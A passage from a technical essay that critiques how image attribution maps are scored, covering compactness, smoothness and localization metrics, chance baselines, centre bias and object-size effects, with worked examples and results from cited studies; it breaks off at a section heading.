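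2. Turn these pixels into a graph by linking each one to its 500 nearest neighbours among them. Each link has a length, which is the distance between the two pixels.
3. Find the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links with the smallest total length that still joins all the pixels together. Divide the number of pixels by this length. The result is about 1 for a solid region, where every link in the tree has length 1, and lower for scattered pixels.
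4. Draw the convex hull, the tightest outline without dents that encloses all the pixels, and take one divided by the square root of its area.
5. Multiply the results of steps 3 and 4, then multiply by the length of the image's diagonal to get numbers of a convenient size.

With |V| for the number of pixels, L for the length of the tree, A for the area of the hull, and *h* and *w* for the height and width of the image, the formula is

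MST-C = √(h² + w²) × (|V| / L) × (1 / √A)

Higher values mean a more compact map. In the cow map, the tree has length 3 and the hull through the centres of the four pixels has an area of 1, so the score is 5.66 × 4/3 × 1, or 7.5. The grass map also has four adjoining pixels and a tree of length 3, but its pixels lie in a straight line, so the hull has no area. In this case Mesgari and colleagues substitute the image's diagonal for √A, which lowers the score to 1.3. The faithful grass map scores less than a fifth as much as the cow map because of its shape.

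Mesgari and colleagues applied the measure to 250 photographs from PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of everyday scenes. They used the image networks ResNet-34, VGG-16 and SimCLR, the last of which learned from pictures without labels. The average scores in the table are about 100 times what the formula gives, so only comparisons between them matter.

| Attribution method | ResNet-34 | VGG-16 | SimCLR |
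|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 265 | 198 | not tested |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, three variants | 131–145 | 119–140 | 120–136 |
| SHAP | 116 | 118 | 122 |
| Integrated Gradients | 116 | 118 | 119 |

Most of Grad-CAM's lead on ResNet-34 comes from the hull. The square root of the hull's area averaged 124 for Grad-CAM and 220 for Integrated Gradients, close to the maximum of 223 for the whole picture. A few stray pixels near the corners can stretch the hull that far, so this part of the measure barely differs from one speckled map to another.

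The scores correlated with the Gini index, with a correlation as high as 0.85 for one method on SimCLR. They had no consistent correlation with a localization score or with ROAD, a deletion test that fills in the removed pixels from their surroundings. Mesgari and colleagues had expected this, and they conclude that good structure in a map is not evidence that the map is correct.

They also argue that MST-C adds something to the sparsity measures, using pairs of maps that tie on sparsity but differ in compactness. In one pair, the effective complexities are 50,172 and 50,176, while the MST-C scores are 125 and 161. This pair is weaker evidence than it looks because the image has exactly 50,176 pixels. One map has the worst possible effective complexity and the other is four below it, so the tie is little evidence that the maps are similar.

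It is less certain that MST-C measures legibility. Mesgari and colleagues ran no user study to test their claim that it captures which heat maps people perceive as legible, though they list one as future work. They report that the measure favours blobs. When they made the maps of layer-wise relevance propagation steadily coarser, the score peaked at 308 with the first ten layers coarsened, but they thought the maps looked best with only about one layer coarsened. By the same formula and scale, a solid square of 100×100 pixels placed anywhere in the picture would score about 320, more than any method in the table.

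### The argument for coherence

There are two arguments for preferring coherent maps. The first is that objects are contiguous, so the evidence for them should be too. DFKI expects relevant information to lie in a smooth and coherent region of the input. The second is that a reader can recognize an ear or a wheel in a highlighted region but can't interpret an isolated pixel.

Smooth, connected maps are plausibly easier for people to read, though there is little direct evidence for the measures above. Objects also tend to occupy connected regions of an image, but a model need not rely on whole objects.

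A better argument is that much of the speckle has a known cause unrelated to what the model has learned. *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) separated attribution maps into coarse and fine patterns. Gradient-based methods produced maps with stronger fine patterns and lower faithfulness scores than methods that only edit the input and observe the output.

Muzellec and colleagues traced the fine patterns largely to max-pooling, a step in which a network shrinks an image by keeping only the largest value in each small block. The gradient then flows back only through the position of that value, which leaves a checkerboard. They found a similar pattern in an untrained ResNet-50 network, and much less of it when they replaced max-pooling with averaging. When they filtered out the fine patterns, the gradient predicted the network's response to small changes in the input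 nearly as well as before.

Their remedy, FORGrad, removes all patterns finer than a cut-off, and it raised the faithfulness scores of every gradient-based method they tried. This is good evidence that some smoothing can make a map more accurate. But they chose the cut-off separately for each network and method, picking the value that gave the best faithfulness score on a set of training images. A researcher who chose the smoothest map instead would filter well past that cut-off.

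### Evidence that is scattered or finely detailed

A model can also rely on texture, thin lines or many small details in different places. The leaf classifier in the previous section used fine details, so the correct map for it would score badly on most coherence measures.

Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022) point out in *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* that a map required to be smooth can show roughly where the evidence is, but cannot separate a fine pattern from whatever lies beside or behind it. If a classifier recognizes a fence by its wires, a smooth map has to highlight the field between them as well, and a reader could easily conclude that the model relies on the field.

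### Coherence from blurring and enlargement

Blurring a map after the attribution method has finished can improve its smoothness score without using any information about the model. For example, spreading the score in the one-pixel map of the cow image evenly over the 3×3 block around the pixel lowers the sum of neighbour differences from 4 to 0.67, which is better than the grass map's 1.

Grad-CAM does something similar when it enlarges its coarse result, typically a 7×7 grid of scores. In a photograph of 224×224 pixels, each score covers a square 32 pixels wide, and interpolation fills in gradual transitions between the squares. Enlarging a grid of 49 random numbers in the same way would produce an equally smooth map. Muzellec and colleagues note that the resulting Grad-CAM maps often lack fine detail.

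Mesgari and colleagues tested the effect of resolution by resizing maps to between 16×16 and 512×512 pixels. Grad-CAM's lead in compactness shrank as resolution increased, though the ranking of the methods barely changed. They suggest that leaving out the network's early layers may improve maps by shifting attention from single pixels to meaningful structures. This may well help a reader, but their experiment measured only compactness. They also found that one variant of layer-wise relevance propagation scored higher on ResNet-34 (131) than on VGG-16 (119) because the way ResNet shrinks images created an artifact that grouped the pixels into clusters.

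A map's structure can also come from the photograph. Integrated Gradients multiplies gradients by pixel values, and Smilkov and colleagues warn that this can copy a black-and-white edge from the picture into the map even when the gradients contain no edge. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, cite research in which some methods gave the same map whatever the network's parameters were, so those maps did not depend on what the network had learned.

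### Smoother maps in faithfulness tests

If coherence indicated faithfulness, smoother maps should do better in tests that run the model on edited inputs. Whether they do depends on the test.

Myana and colleagues compared SmoothGrad with Integrated Gradients on six ImageNet networks. They measured spatial noise with a small filter that compares each pixel with the eight around it and gives zero wherever the scores are flat or change at a steady rate. SmoothGrad's maps had less noise on all six networks and overlapped more with the object, but SmoothGrad scored worse than Integrated Gradients in all eighteen faithfulness comparisons. On ResNet-101, restoring pixels from highest to lowest score gave an average confidence of 0.18 for SmoothGrad and 0.40 for Integrated Gradients, where higher is better.

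Differences in scale may explain part of the gap in noise scores. The noise score is the negative logarithm of the noise variance, with no correction for the size of the values in the map, so dividing every value in the map by ten improves the score by 2. SmoothGrad led by about 1.9 to 3.5.

The faithfulness results also need caution, because Wang and Wang found that deleting single pixels can favour scattered maps for reasons unrelated to the original picture. Myana and colleagues also used FunnyBirds, a set of artificial bird pictures from which a researcher can remove a whole beak or wing. This test adds up the attribution on each part and checks whether removing the parts with the highest totals changes the output most. SmoothGrad beat Integrated Gradients on two of the three networks (0.71 to 0.67 on VGG-16 and 0.78 to 0.65 on ViT-B) and lost on ResNet-50 (0.55 to 0.59). So SmoothGrad's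 poor results on ImageNet may come partly from deleting pixels one at a time.

Other tests can favour smooth maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) used a test that deletes the highest-scoring pixels from a whole dataset, retrains the network and measures the loss of accuracy. Grad-CAM did slightly better than the paper's own method, InputIBA. The researchers suspected that the smoothness of Grad-CAM's maps explained the difference, and the gap closed when they smoothed their own maps and ran the test again. Smoothing a finished map adds no information about the model, so the improvement may have come from deleting the evidence in each picture more thoroughly.

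Myana and colleagues also varied the smoothness of a single method, their own version of Integrated Gradients, using a setting that controls how equal the pixel weights are. As the weights became more equal, the noise score kept improving, but the scores for faithfulness and overlap with the object peaked at an intermediate setting. They advise using noise scores only alongside tests of faithfulness and localization.

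### Methods with smoothness built in

Some attribution methods produce smooth maps because their designers told them to. Fong and Vedaldi look for a mask, a map that marks which pixels to keep and which to blur away, by trying to change the model's output as much as possible while blurring as little as possible. They add a penalty for differences between neighbouring values in the mask, and they compute the mask on a grid of 28×28 cells before enlarging it eightfold. Fong and colleagues summarize the approach, in the version that preserves the output, as choosing the mask *m* that maximizes

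response − λ‖m‖₁ − βS(m)

The response is the model's output when everything outside the mask is blurred, ‖m‖₁ is the total size of the mask, and S(m) is larger for more irregular shapes. The researcher chooses the weights λ and β. *Neural Image Compression and Explanation* (2019) also penalises differences between neighbouring values to make its explanations more coherent.

Praising such a method for its small, smooth maps is circular. The second term is close to a sparsity score and the third is a coherence score, so good scores mainly show that the optimization worked. Raising β gives a smoother mask for the same model and picture. Fong and colleagues object that the three terms have no common unit, so different weights give different masks with no clear way to compare them. Their own method fixes the mask's area in advance and searches only among masks with a guaranteed level of smoothness,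 so it maximizes only the response.

*Extremal Contours* (Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues, 2025) goes further and allows only a single smooth, closed outline, described by 13 numbers. It presents the compactness of the resulting regions as an advantage over other methods. On 100 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-50 network, the method's average Gini index was 0.86, against 0.59 for Integrated Gradients. This is expected, because the method can only return a filled shape. Its faithfulness score was 0.05, against 0.07 for Integrated Gradients and 0.09 for the smooth masks of Fong and colleagues, but the margins of error were too wide to rank the three. The outline cannot represent holes or deep indentations and fits elongated objects poorly, so it would look compact even where the model's evidence is not compact.

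A good argument for these constraints is that they can improve a mask's faithfulness as well as its appearance. Fong and Vedaldi found that without a smoothness penalty, the search tends to settle on masks that exploit quirks of the network. One mask had swirls along the rim of a cup, and another put sharp, unnatural marks in the sky instead of deleting the pole that the network had recognized. These masks change the output, so they reveal something about the network, but they don't show how it handles ordinary photographs. Requiring a simple, regular shape rules most of them out.

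This justifies the constraint, but the resulting smoothness still isn't evidence for the map, and there are other ways to exclude artificial masks. Kolek and colleagues describe the image as a sum of edges and textures at different scales and angles, then mask these components instead of the pixels. The mask must keep only a few components, but it doesn't have to be smooth. For idealized continuous images, they prove that this masking cannot create an edge that was absent from the original, and in their experiments on digital photographs the method was not prone to such artifacts either. Its explanations consist of a few edges, textures and smooth patches, so they can show a thin or scattered pattern that a smooth mask would blur into its surroundings.

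## Localization: scoring maps by how much they overlap the object

Localization scores compare the map with an annotation mask of the object, so unlike sparsity and coherence scores, they take into account what the highlighted pixels show. In the cow image, the mask is the central 2×2 block. Some datasets provide the object's exact outline, and others only a bounding box, which is a rectangle around it.

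### Four localization scores

The pointing game uses only the highest-scoring pixel. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) introduced it for crowded pictures. The researcher picks a class that appears in the picture, makes the map for that class, and counts a hit if the map's highest point lies on any marked object of the class. The score is the share of hits, averaged over classes. If the class is "cow", a map that peaks on a cow's ear counts as a hit even if all its other attribution is on the grass.

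The original version also accepted a peak up to 15 pixels outside the object, to be fair to a method whose maps were only seven pixels across on the shorter side. When several pixels tie for the peak, *Playing the network backward* (2026) counts a hit if any of them lies in the mask, so a uniform map always scores a hit.

Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the attribution that falls inside the mask. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, define it as

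mass accuracy = R_within / R_total

where R_within is the sum of the scores inside the mask and R_total is the sum over the whole image. It ignores where in the mask the attribution lies and how many pixels share it. It also requires a map without negative scores, so the researcher first has to drop or convert any evidence against the class. Other papers call the same ratio "attribution localization" or "energy".

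Arras and colleagues also propose relevance rank accuracy, which is the share of the map's *K* highest-scoring pixels that lie in the mask, where *K* is the number of pixels in the mask. It doesn't account for the size of the scores, the order within the top *K*, or anything ranked below *K*.

Intersection over union (IoU) turns the map into a mask by keeping only the pixels above a threshold. It then divides the number of pixels in both this mask and the object's mask by the number in at least one of them. It ignores differences between scores on the same side of the threshold, and the choice of threshold varies. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, describes keeping a fixed number of the highest-scoring pixels. *READ* (2026), which introduces an attribution method for video, keeps the top 25%, and Myana and colleagues average IoU over 19 thresholds.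 Pixel average precision avoids relying on a single threshold by averaging the share of highlighted pixels that lie in the object's mask as the highlighted area grows.

The table gives the four main scores for the cow image, with ties broken at random and the IoU threshold at half the map's highest score.

| Map | Pointing game | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow map | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
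| One-pixel map | 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Uniform map | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Grass map | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The grass map, the only faithful one, comes last on every score, behind even the uniform map.

These scores can also rank real methods differently. *READ* reports that an older method, MambaLRP, did best on the pointing game and IoU, while its own method put a larger share of the attribution inside the boxes. This held for all three sizes of the video model tested.

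### The argument from overlap to faithfulness

To treat a localization score as evidence of faithfulness, a researcher needs an argument like this:

1. The object determines the label.
2. An accurate model therefore relies on the object.
3. A faithful map therefore lies on the object.
4. So the map that lies more on the object is the more faithful one.

Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, rely on part of this argument. They treat the features inside a bounding box as more relevant to the label and describe maps with better localization scores as more "accurate" (their quotation marks). They also call it naive to assume that everything inside the box is relevant.

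*Respect the Model* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2024) defines localization as accurately identifying the regions that are crucial during the model's inference, but measures it with the pointing game and the share of attribution inside the object's outline. Both measures check whether attribution falls on the object, so they fit the definition only if the model relies on the object.

The premise that the object determines the label is reasonable for photographs of animals and vehicles, because people chose the labels by looking at the object. The masks are less dependable, since Wang and colleagues found many bounding boxes that missed relevant objects or were too big to isolate the relevant features.

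Masks can be unreliable even when nobody drew them by hand. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026) studied a detector of AI-generated photographs in online shopping reviews. AI tools had partly edited 368 of the photographs, and the mask for each one marked the region that the tool was asked to change. In the median photograph, 17.5% of the changed area lay outside the mask, and in 37 photographs more than half of it did.

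### Accurate models that rely on something else

Some real models classify images accurately without relying on the object. The best-known case is in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which examined two image classifiers on photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, a dataset also used in the first pointing game experiments. One classifier was a neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique. Both recognized horses very accurately by the standards of the time.

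Layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted the horse and rider for the neural network, but for the Fisher vector classifier it highlighted the lower left corner of the picture, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag naming their source. Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag by editing the pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened that classifier's decision but hardly affected the neural network's. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

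The test photographs had the same tags as the training photographs, so the accuracy figures did not reveal the problem. The map that did reveal it would have received a lower score on every localization metric. Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the maps for all the horse pictures and found that the classifier also sometimes relied on hurdles and other riding equipment. The neural network used a different shortcut, recognizing some aeroplanes by the artificial padding at the edges of the picture.

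Researchers call this Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to understand questions but was reading the questioners' faces. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) reports it in several kinds of task, including classification and anomaly detection.

Kuturin and colleagues recently found a shortcut with no particular location. An early version of their detector scored 0.9999 out of 1 on test photographs of products it had never seen. The real photographs were WebP files and the generated ones were JPEGs. When the team converted the generated ones to WebP, the score fell to 0.7254, so the detector had mostly learned to recognize the file format. Compression leaves traces across the whole picture, so no object mask could capture that evidence.

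In medical images, it is often unclear whether a low overlap score is due to the model or the map. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained a network to distinguish three types of brain tumour in MRI scans. It classified pituitary tumours with 95% accuracy, but the peak of the Grad-CAM map fell on the tumour in only 7% of those scans, and 3% of the attribution lay inside it. They cite earlier work showing that other cues in this dataset, such as the anatomy visible in the chosen slice, can reveal the tumour type, but they do not claim that their network used such cues. The low scores could also come from Grad-CAM or from the small size of the tumours.

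### Models that use part of the object, or its surroundings

A faithful map may not match the mask even when the model relies on the object. Arras and colleagues object that IoU favours maps that cover the object's whole surface, while a classifier may need only part of it. If the cow model used only one pixel on the cow's head, a map with all its attribution on that pixel would be exactly right but have an IoU of 0.25, while the cow map would still have an IoU of 1.

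Of their own two scores, only mass accuracy avoids this problem, although they present both as free of it. Mass accuracy would be 1 for both maps. Rank accuracy reaches 1 only if the top *K* pixels fill the entire mask, so the correct one-pixel map would average 0.40.

Mass accuracy has a different weakness when a model uses both the object and its surroundings. Suppose 70% of a model's evidence for "cow" comes from the animal and 30% from the pasture. A faithful map then has a mass accuracy of 0.7, and any map that scores higher understates the pasture's role. Even a model that recognizes cows only by their shape may use some background, because an outline is a contrast between the animal and whatever is next to it. Arras and colleagues placed the objects in their test images close together partly to discourage models from using the empty space around them.

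### High overlap without the model

The final step of the argument is invalid because even if every faithful map lay on the object, a map on the object could still be unfaithful. A person who had never run the model could get a perfect score by tracing the cow by hand. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* makes the same point about IoU, noting that a map can match the mask perfectly because it follows the annotation, even though the model relies on features outside the mask.

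Kuturin and colleagues tested this with an improved detector and 200 of the edited photographs. One of their comparison maps marked the edges in the picture without using the detector, and its peak fell inside the edited region 65% of the time. Among the attribution methods that gave a usable map for every photograph, the best was occlusion, which hides one patch at a time and records the change in output. Its peak fell inside the edited region 60.5% of the time.

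A deletion test separated occlusion from the edge map. Deleting the regions that occlusion highlighted lowered the detector's output by 0.176 more than deleting random regions. For the edge map, the difference was 0.015, with a margin of error that included zero. The two measures also disagreed in the opposite direction for one method, which located the edits worse than a random map by pixel average precision (0.138 against 0.170) but beat it in the deletion test.

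The deletion test may favour occlusion, because the researchers deleted regions by blurring them, which is also how their version of occlusion works. On an earlier detector, replacing regions with an average colour instead of a blur reversed the result for one family of methods.

### When attribution off the object is probably an error

Defenders of localization scores can show that the model being explained relies on the object, rather than claim that all accurate models do. If a model takes nearly all its evidence from the object, attribution on the background is probably a mistake. Errors that scatter attribution at random will put much of it off the object, so a noisier method should score lower on average over many images. The methods being compared explain the same model on the same images, so differences in their scores cannot come from differences in what the model used.

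This is a good argument, but it depends on how much of the evidence is on the object. Call that share *s*. If *s* is 1, a higher mass accuracy is always closer to the truth. If *s* is 0.7, maps with mass accuracies of 0.9 and 0.5 are equally far off, but the first scores higher. Comparing methods on the same model doesn't fix this, because a method that exaggerates the object's role will do so consistently across images.

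Before using a localization score this way, a researcher therefore has to establish several things:

- The model relies on the object, and on little else, in the pictures used for the comparison. Accuracy cannot show this. Moving the object to a new background or cutting out a suspected cue can, provided that the edits don't themselves confuse the model.
- The mask covers the evidence, including any background at the object's edge that helps to define its shape.
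- The score does not penalize a map for leaving out parts of the object that the model ignores. This favours mass accuracy or the pointing game over IoU.
- The map scores better than maps made without the model, whose scores depend heavily on the object's size and position.

Arras and colleagues argue that the first condition cannot be guaranteed for real photographs, so they generated artificial images with an uninformative background.

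Even with all four in place, the score works better for rejecting maps than for confirming them. A map with most of its attribution on the background must be wrong about such a model. But a map that puts all its attribution on the cow's tail gets a perfect score for mass accuracy even if the model uses only the head.

### What researchers now conclude from overlap

Recent papers often report localization separately from faithfulness. *PhaseWin Search Framework Enable Efficient Object-Level Interpretation* (2025), for example, reports them under separate headings and measures localization only on objects that the model detected correctly. This excludes the model's errors but still includes correct detections that relied on a shortcut.

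Myana and colleagues report that ERIG, their version of Integrated Gradients, improved localization on ImageNet photographs by about 28% on average over the next-best method. They take this as evidence of "effective localization capability", which is a narrower claim than faithfulness. On one network, ViT-Base, ERIG had an average IoU of 0.120, compared with 0.007 for a competing method, IDGI. But the two methods scored almost the same when the researchers restored pixels in order of rank (0.693 and 0.692, where higher is better) and when they deleted them (0.490 and 0.494, where lower is better).

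Myana and colleagues explain that the faithfulness tests use only the ranking of the pixels and so miss other differences between maps. But their IoU may depend as much on how concentrated a map's scores are as on where the high scores fall. They rescale each map from 0 to 1 and ignore pixels below a threshold, which is never lower than 0.05. IDGI weights pixels by their squared gradients, so a few pixels can score so high that, after rescaling, most of the object falls below every threshold. Its IoU would then be close to zero even if every highlighted pixel lay on the object. A rank accuracy score would show whether IDGI highlights the wrong place.

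In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) draw the stronger conclusion that their maps reflect where objects are and are not an artifact of the training objective. They train a second network, the explainer, to produce maps that do well on deletion and insertion tests. Because this could reward maps that merely exploit the tests, they also compare the maps with object outlines. The explainer's IoU was 0.667, higher than that of two of its three rivals.

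Good overlap is evidence against one kind of artifact, in which the explainer finds meaningless specks that happen to disrupt the classifier. But we might expect the maps to follow objects anyway, because the explainer is built on DINOv3, a large pretrained image network, and is trained with a penalty on isolated peaks. It could have learned to outline the main object in a picture without learning much about how the classifier uses that object.

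The paper's results show that a method's overlap score does little to predict its scores on the other tests. On the classifier used for the IoU comparison, the three methods with the highest IoU ranked in the opposite order on the combined insertion and deletion score, although the two comparisons used different sets of pictures.

| Method | IoU | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|
| MDA | 0.702 | 0.397 |
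| Schinagl and colleagues' explainer | 0.667 | 0.418 |
| TIS | 0.586 | 0.439 |

Schinagl and colleagues also tested a deliberate shortcut. They retrained a classifier with a small white circle in every training picture of sunglasses, and its accuracy on sunglasses pictures with the circle rose to 100%. Their explainer, trained on the original classifier, at first highlighted general features of the class. Its maps shifted to the circle only after a few rounds of adjustment using the retrained classifier's outputs. A localization score with the sunglasses as the mask would probably have fallen as the maps became more accurate.

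Akter and colleagues argue against drawing any conclusions about faithfulness from overlap. They retrained their tumour network with an extra objective that flipping or cropping a scan should change its Grad-CAM map in the same way. The training did not use the tumour masks, but overlap with the tumours improved. The pointing game score rose from 27% to 36%, and the share of attribution inside the tumour rose from 11% to 18%.

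The faithfulness results were mixed. The insertion score improved from 0.73 to 0.78, the deletion score worsened from 0.36 to 0.41, and the score on a test that removes whole regions stayed at 0.57. These differences are small and come from one dataset and one random seed. The comparison is also between two networks, so the higher overlap may mean that the retrained one relies more on the tumour, not that the maps explain the model better. Akter and colleagues recommend reporting overlap and faithfulness separately and stating when they disagree.

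## How object size and position distort the scores

Even a map made without the model puts some of its attribution on the object, and more when the object is large or near the middle of the picture. The score that such a map would get is the chance level, and a localization score means little without it. For example, Akter and colleagues found only 3% of the attribution inside pituitary tumours, which is better than chance only if the tumours fill less than 3% of the scan.

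### Chance levels

Suppose the annotation mask contains *K* of the image's *d* pixels, so the object fills a fraction *p* = *K*/*d* of the picture. Three of the localization scores then have a chance level of *p*:

- Mass accuracy: a uniform map gives every pixel 1/*d* of the attribution, so the *K* pixels in the mask hold *K*/*d* = *p*. Randomly shuffling the pixels of any other map gives the same result on average, because each score is equally likely to land anywhere.
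- Rank accuracy: in a random ranking, each of the top *K* pixels has a probability *p* of lying in the mask. The expected number inside is *pK*, and dividing by *K* gives *p*.
- Pointing game: a random point lands on the object with probability *p*.

In the cow image, *p* is 4/16, which is why the uniform map scored 0.25 on all three.

The chance level of IoU depends on how many pixels pass the threshold. If all of them pass, IoU is *p*, the fraction of the picture that the object fills. If the mask has *K* pixels and *K* random pixels pass, about *pK* of them lie in the mask. The union is then about 2*K* − *pK* pixels, so IoU is about *p*/(2 − *p*), or 0.14 for an object that fills a quarter of the picture.

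The 15-pixel tolerance in the original pointing game raises the chance level, and by a larger factor for small objects. A 50×50-pixel box fills 1.3% of a 500×375-pixel photograph, but 3.3% of the photograph lies inside the box or within 15 pixels of it. For a 300×300-pixel box, the share rises from 48% to 58%.

Chance levels on the standard datasets are high. In *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019) used bounding boxes as masks and found that a uniform map had an average mass accuracy of 0.32 on PASCAL VOC 2007 and 0.55 on ImageNet. A method that put half its attribution inside the boxes would therefore be well above chance on VOC but below it on ImageNet. *Playing the network backward* still used the same ratio in 2026, along with the pointing game.

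How researchers prepare the photographs can also change *p*. Kohlbrenner and colleagues cropped the ImageNet photographs to a central square, but they resized the VOC photographs whole because many of the objects are off centre. Cropping a 4:3 photograph to a square removes a quarter of it, so an object that filled 40% of the original and lies entirely inside the square fills 53% of the cropped version.

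### Sparsity and object size

Sparsity scores change in the opposite direction, getting worse as the object grows. A flat map that covers exactly the object has a Gini index of 1 − *K*/*d*, or 1 − *p*, by the formula for equal scores. That is 0.90 for an object that fills 10% of the picture and 0.40 for one that fills 60%. Entropy, where lower is better, is ln *K*, so it also gets worse.

A perfect mask of a large object gets a poor sparsity score. On the datasets that Kohlbrenner and colleagues used, a method that evenly filled every bounding box would have a mass accuracy of 1 on every image. Its average Gini index would be 0.68 on VOC but 0.45 on ImageNet, purely because ImageNet's boxes fill more of the picture.

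Requiring good scores for both sparsity and localization does not solve this. If an object fills 60% of the picture, a map that evenly highlights the whole object has a Gini index of 0.40, while one that evenly highlights only a tenth of it has a Gini index of 0.94. Both maps have a mass accuracy of 1. A map therefore scores better overall if it highlights only a small part of the object, whether or not the model relies on that part.

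### Always pointing at the centre

Photographers tend to put their subject near the middle, so a guess that ignores the model can do much better than *p*. When Fong and colleagues ran the pointing game in 2019, they included a baseline that always picks the centre of the picture. They used the VOC 2007 test set (4,952 pictures) and the COCO 2014 validation set (about 50,000 pictures of everyday scenes).

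They also reported results for a difficult subset of each dataset, which the creators of the game chose. *There and Back Again* (Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues, 2020) defines this subset as the images where the annotations for the chosen class cover less than 25% of the picture and at least one other class is present. The table shows the percentage of hits on VGG-16 for the baseline and some of the methods.

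| Method | VOC, all | VOC, difficult | COCO, all | COCO, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the picture | 69.6 | 42.4 | 27.8 | 19.5 |
| DeConvNet (deconvolution) | 67.5 | 44.2 | 30.7 | 23.0 |
| Gradient | 76.3 | 56.9 | 37.7 | 31.4 |
| Excitation Backprop | 77.1 | 56.6 | 39.8 | 32.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6 | 74.0 | 54.2 | 49.0 |
| Fong and colleagues' masks | 88.0 | 76.1 | 51.5 | 45.9 |

On the full VOC test set, DeConvNet did worse than the baseline of always pointing at the centre. It also fell below this baseline on ResNet-50, where it scored 68.6%. It beat the baseline in the other three columns, but by no more than 3.5 points.

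The baseline's 69.6% owes a lot to the position of objects as well as their size. Based on the average box size that Kohlbrenner and colleagues measured, a random point would hit about 32% of the time on VOC, or somewhat more with the 15-pixel tolerance. The comparison is rough, because the pointing game averages over classes, while their figure averages over every pair of an image and a class present in it. But the gap is too large for size alone to explain.

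The baseline falls to 27.8% on COCO for at least two reasons. COCO's objects are smaller, and they are annotated with outlines rather than the boxes used in VOC. An outline encloses less of the picture than a box around the same object, so a guess is less likely to land inside it.

Grad-CAM normally does well, but Rebuffi and colleagues found that it did worse than the centre baseline at most of the ResNet-50 layers they tested. It reached about 90% only at the last convolutional layer, where people normally use it. They explain that Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the whole picture, so it has to get information about location from the layer's activation patterns. In earlier layers, those patterns respond to a dog and a cat alike.

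Whether DeConvNet scores below the centre baseline also depends on image resolution. *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (Elliott, Law and Russell, 2019) repeated the VOC experiment with every image enlarged 1.5 times. Each object still filled the same share of its image, so the centre baseline stayed at 69.6%. DeConvNet rose from 67.5% to 75.0% and the gradient method from 76.3% to 84.6%. Fong and colleagues' masks fell from 88.0% to 86.4%, behind Grad-CAM at 89.1%.

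Elliott and colleagues attribute the general improvement to the network making predictions for more areas of a larger picture, then taking the maximum over them. An object's size in pixels can therefore affect the result even when *p* is constant, and corrections based on *p* cannot remove this effect.

Researchers tuned some methods to the benchmark. Fong and colleagues searched for masks covering 2.5% to 20% of the image on VOC, but 1.8% to 10% on COCO because its objects are smaller. Elliott and colleagues chose how much to blur their maps by trying different amounts on the first 500 boxes. These are reasonable ways to tune a method, but part of the resulting score comes from knowledge of the dataset.

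### When object size decides the winner

The mix of object sizes in a dataset can determine which of two methods looks better. Suppose large objects fill 50% of the picture and small ones fill 5%. A diffuse method always highlights an even patch, centred on the object, that covers 20% of the picture. A large object contains the whole patch, so the method's mass accuracy is 1. A small object lies inside the patch and gets 5/20 of the attribution, so the mass accuracy is 0.25. A sharp method has a mass accuracy of 0.7 at both sizes.

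If a share *q* of the objects are large, the diffuse method's average is

*q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × 0.25 = 0.25 + 0.75*q*

The diffuse method's average score is above 0.7 only if *q*, the share of large objects, is above 0.6. It scores 0.85 against the other method's 0.70 when 80% of the objects are large, but 0.48 against 0.70 when 30% are. A researcher who saw only the averages would not know that the choice of pictures, rather than any change in the methods, had determined which one scored higher.

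Kohlbrenner and colleagues' ImageNet results show a milder version of this. They compared variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) with other methods on VGG-16. The table gives the average mass accuracy for boxes of different sizes. Composite LRP uses different rules in different layers, and guided backpropagation is a modified gradient method.

| Map | Boxes up to 25% of the picture | Boxes up to 50% | All boxes |
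|---|---|---|---|
| Best composite LRP | 0.397 | 0.534 | 0.714 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.312 | 0.485 | 0.710 |
| LRP with one basic rule | 0.236 | 0.389 | 0.632 |
| Uniform map | 0.128 | 0.260 | 0.547 |

Composite LRP and guided backpropagation score almost the same over all bounding boxes, but composite LRP is clearly better on the small ones. Kohlbrenner and colleagues note that all the methods approach a perfect score once the box covers more than half of the picture, so their scores differ little on large boxes.

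They had also checked that the networks relied mainly on the object, which must be true for such differences to count as differences in accuracy. They replaced either the inside of the box or everything outside it with average colours, and the class score fell further when the object was hidden. The contrast was clearest for small boxes, which is good evidence because hiding the object then removed far less of the picture than hiding the background.

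Size also matters in medical images. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta et al., 2022) compared seven attribution methods with radiologists at locating findings, using IoU and the pointing game. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but all seven did significantly worse than the radiologists. Grad-CAM was furthest behind them on findings that were small or had complex shapes.

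Chance may explain some of that pattern, since a large finding raises a weak method's score more than an expert's. Grad-CAM's low resolution probably contributes too, because its maps cannot match a small or ragged outline.

### Dividing by the object's size

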